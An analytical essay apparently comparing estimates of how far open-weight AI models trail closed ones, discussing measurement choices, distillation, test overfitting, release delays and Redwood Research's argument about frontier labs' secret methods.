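| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General index, January to May 2026 | 4, or 6 under the strict rule |
| 17-test analysis, 2026 | Public tests | 4 to 6 |
| 17-test analysis, 2026 | Private tests | 8 to 10 |
| AISI, summer 2026 | Cyber tasks and simulated attacks | 4 to 7 |
| Cloutier and colleagues, August 2026 | Time to match the first agent models | 4.8 and 6 |
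| Mozilla, September 2026 | Length of task | 4.4 |
| Barry, October 2026 | Cyber index | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka, December 2026 | General index, best open-weight model | 3 |

### Why the estimates disagree

Researchers can disagree about the delay even for the same pair of models. Raschka considers DeepSeek's R1 level with OpenAI's first reasoning model when R1 came out 130 days later. On the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose, R1 was still 12 points behind, and DeepSeek closed the gap only with an updated version in May 2025.

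The gap also depends on the day it is measured. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind by Raschka's count when Moonshot released its weights on 4 November 2026. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because no better open-weight model had come out. An average over every day includes this waiting time, which a release-day measurement leaves out.

Some of the difference comes from which models are compared. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023. That is about twice its 2025 estimate for open-weight models, a group that included Meta's. In December 2026, however, the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was almost six months behind, twice as far as the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro.

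The gap can disappear depending on which tests are used. In June 2026, Dborin's *Prediction* (2026) extended the trend in another Artificial Analysis index and projected that the gap would reach zero on 3 December. But across 18 of the company's tests, the average gap had stayed flat at just under five months. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that GLM-5.3 beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, although Barry put the same model more than half a year behind on the broader cyber index.

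Finally, a month is not a fixed amount of progress. Mozilla found that closed models could complete tasks 1.74 times as long as open-weight ones. With closed models doubling their task length every 5.5 months, that ratio corresponds to the lag of 4.4 months:

ratio = 2^(lag / doubling time) = 2^(4.4 / 5.5) ≈ 1.74

With the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November, the same ratio would mean a lag of only 2.9 months. Open-weight models can therefore seem to catch up just because the leading models are improving faster.

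### The argument that closed developers have few secrets

Buck argues that AI companies don't have much "secret sauce", because open-weight models are not far behind even though their developers have less compute and worse data. If closed developers also had much better methods, the gap should be larger.

A simple model shows how strong this argument can be. Suppose a model's ability depends only on its effective compute, meaning its training compute C multiplied by the efficiency e of its developer's methods and data. If the effective compute of the best closed models grows by a factor of g each year, and open-weight models are τ years behind, then

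e(closed) / e(open) = g^τ × C(open) / C(closed)

Suppose training compute grows fourfold a year and efficiency tenfold, so that g is 40, and closed developers use ten times as much compute as open ones. With a gap of four months, the ratio of closed to open efficiency is 40^(1/3) / 10, or about 0.34. Closed developers would then be less efficient than open ones, so they would have no valuable secrets.

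The answer depends heavily on the gap. The ratio is 0.63 at six months and 1.6, in favour of the closed developers, at nine months, which is the middle of the estimate from private tests. The two sides are equal at about seven and a half months, and the published estimates fall both above and below that figure.

The tenfold difference in compute is also rough. Epoch AI found that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, but those totals include experiments and serving customers. The difference between individual models may be smaller. Epoch AI lists 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek V4 and a speculative estimate of 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5, about seven times as much.

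### Catching up without the method

Distillation is the most serious problem for the argument because it passes on abilities without the methods that produced them. Buck concedes in a footnote that open-weight models probably relied on substantial distillation and that the capability gap therefore understates how far behind their algorithms are.

Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a developer come close to the best models with several times less compute. It takes little data, as about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1. MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Epoch AI calls its evidence patchy, and part of it comes from companies distilling their own models. For example, people preferred GPT-5 to the much smaller GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, though GPT-5 mini did much worse on some tests.

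If distillation saved open developers a factor of five, the ratio of 0.34 at a four-month gap would become 1.7. Closed developers would then have the better methods after all, and the short gap would partly reflect how easily rivals can copy their models' outputs.

Distillation is unlikely to explain everything. Epoch AI points out that a model usually needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning, with practice environments, to reason well in many settings. Open-weight developers that release good reasoning models must therefore know a fair amount about this kind of training.

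A closed model may be ahead because its developer could afford a bigger training run, so even a long gap doesn't prove that the developer has secret methods.

### Tests and models that flatter the open side

Developers can also raise their scores on public tests without improving their models much, by building practice environments that closely resemble the tests, as Cloutier and colleagues describe. Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on the group's own tests, but they still prefer Fable for daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

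The gap on private tests is nearly twice as long, which fits this explanation. But problems with the testing could account for part of the difference. To keep their questions private, testers often run open-weight models through outside hosting companies, whose software sometimes makes a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI also had access to some of the problems in FrontierMath, a private mathematics test, which could have raised closed models' scores.

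All these comparisons count from the release of a closed model, but the developer had the model before then, about seven months before for GPT-4. If Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, as Cloutier and colleagues assume, 114 days passed before it released Fable 5. Adding that delay to a four-month gap gives nearly eight months. The true correction is smaller, because open-weight developers also need time between training and release. Nobody can correct for models that companies never release, and Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too short for that reason.

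### Redwood Research's estimate

In the May 2026 post for Redwood Research, Buck estimates that a job at a frontier developer, with access to its private information, would be as useful for making AI go well as knowing today what Buck would know two and a half months from now. Buck checked this estimate only by asking company staff informally, and would like someone to do a proper survey.

The figure is low partly because Buck already talks to company staff all the time and hears many rumours. An outsider without those contacts would gain more from the job. An employee also sees only one company, and often only part of it. Buck thinks a technical employee closes more than half the gap in knowledge between a well-connected outsider and the chief executive.

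The guess combines three kinds of knowledge. Buck thinks safety work is the most important area in which employees know more than outsiders, specifically how companies train current models to behave well (including character training), which problems come up, and how companies prevent misuse. Buck would also like to know how employees react to evidence that a model is misaligned, which is hard to judge from outside even though it isn't strictly secret.

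Knowledge of what the newest models can do comes second. OpenAI had long leads here with GPT-4 and o1, but competition now pushes companies to release models soon after testing them. Even for Mythos, which Anthropic at first withheld from the public, test results came out one month after staff began using it.

Buck puts algorithms and architecture last, partly because the capability gap is small. That ranking already relies on the gap, so the 2.5 months aren't independent evidence that closed developers have few secret methods. Buck's other reason is that many secrets wouldn't matter for safety. A trick that halved the cost of training could be very valuable to a rival but add almost nothing to Buck's estimate.

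Buck expects the employees' lead to grow eventually, for example if AI speeds up one company's research enough to put it clearly ahead. Gossip might then stop. Companies may also sell more finished products, such as research assistants and coding agents, which reveal less about the underlying model. And if research speeds up, two months of inside knowledge will cover far more progress than it does now. New laws or pressure from employees could counteract this, and Buck mentions the summaries of internal risks that California's SB 53 requires.

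### From a capability gap to a publication lag

The capability gap is the time between two model releases, whereas the publication lag runs from a company's first use of a technique to its publication. A company can use a technique long before it releases a model and keep it unpublished long afterwards.

The gap between open and closed models can be much shorter than the delay between a lab first using a method and the method becoming public. By Raschka's count, DeepSeek's R1 came out 130 days after the OpenAI model it matched, but OpenAI had probably been using the reasoning training technique for at least 14 months by then. The difference is even larger for GPT-4. DeepSeek's V2 caught up with it after about 14 months, by Epoch AI's count, but OpenAI still hasn't published GPT-4's design.

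The gap helps to show how long a closed developer's methods give it an ability nobody else has. When DeepSeek matched o1 and published its recipe, outsiders had a method that could reach that level, whether or not it was OpenAI's. For someone who wants to know when an ability will spread, as AISI does with hacking, having a public method matters more than whether it is the same as OpenAI's. The gap doesn't show how many other methods OpenAI kept unpublished, or whether they would have made DeepSeek's run cheaper.

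A widening gap would be just as hard to interpret. Epoch AI expects American companies' new data centres and US export controls on chips to increase the American lead in compute over Chinese developers in the near term. The capability gap could then grow even if closed developers published all their methods.
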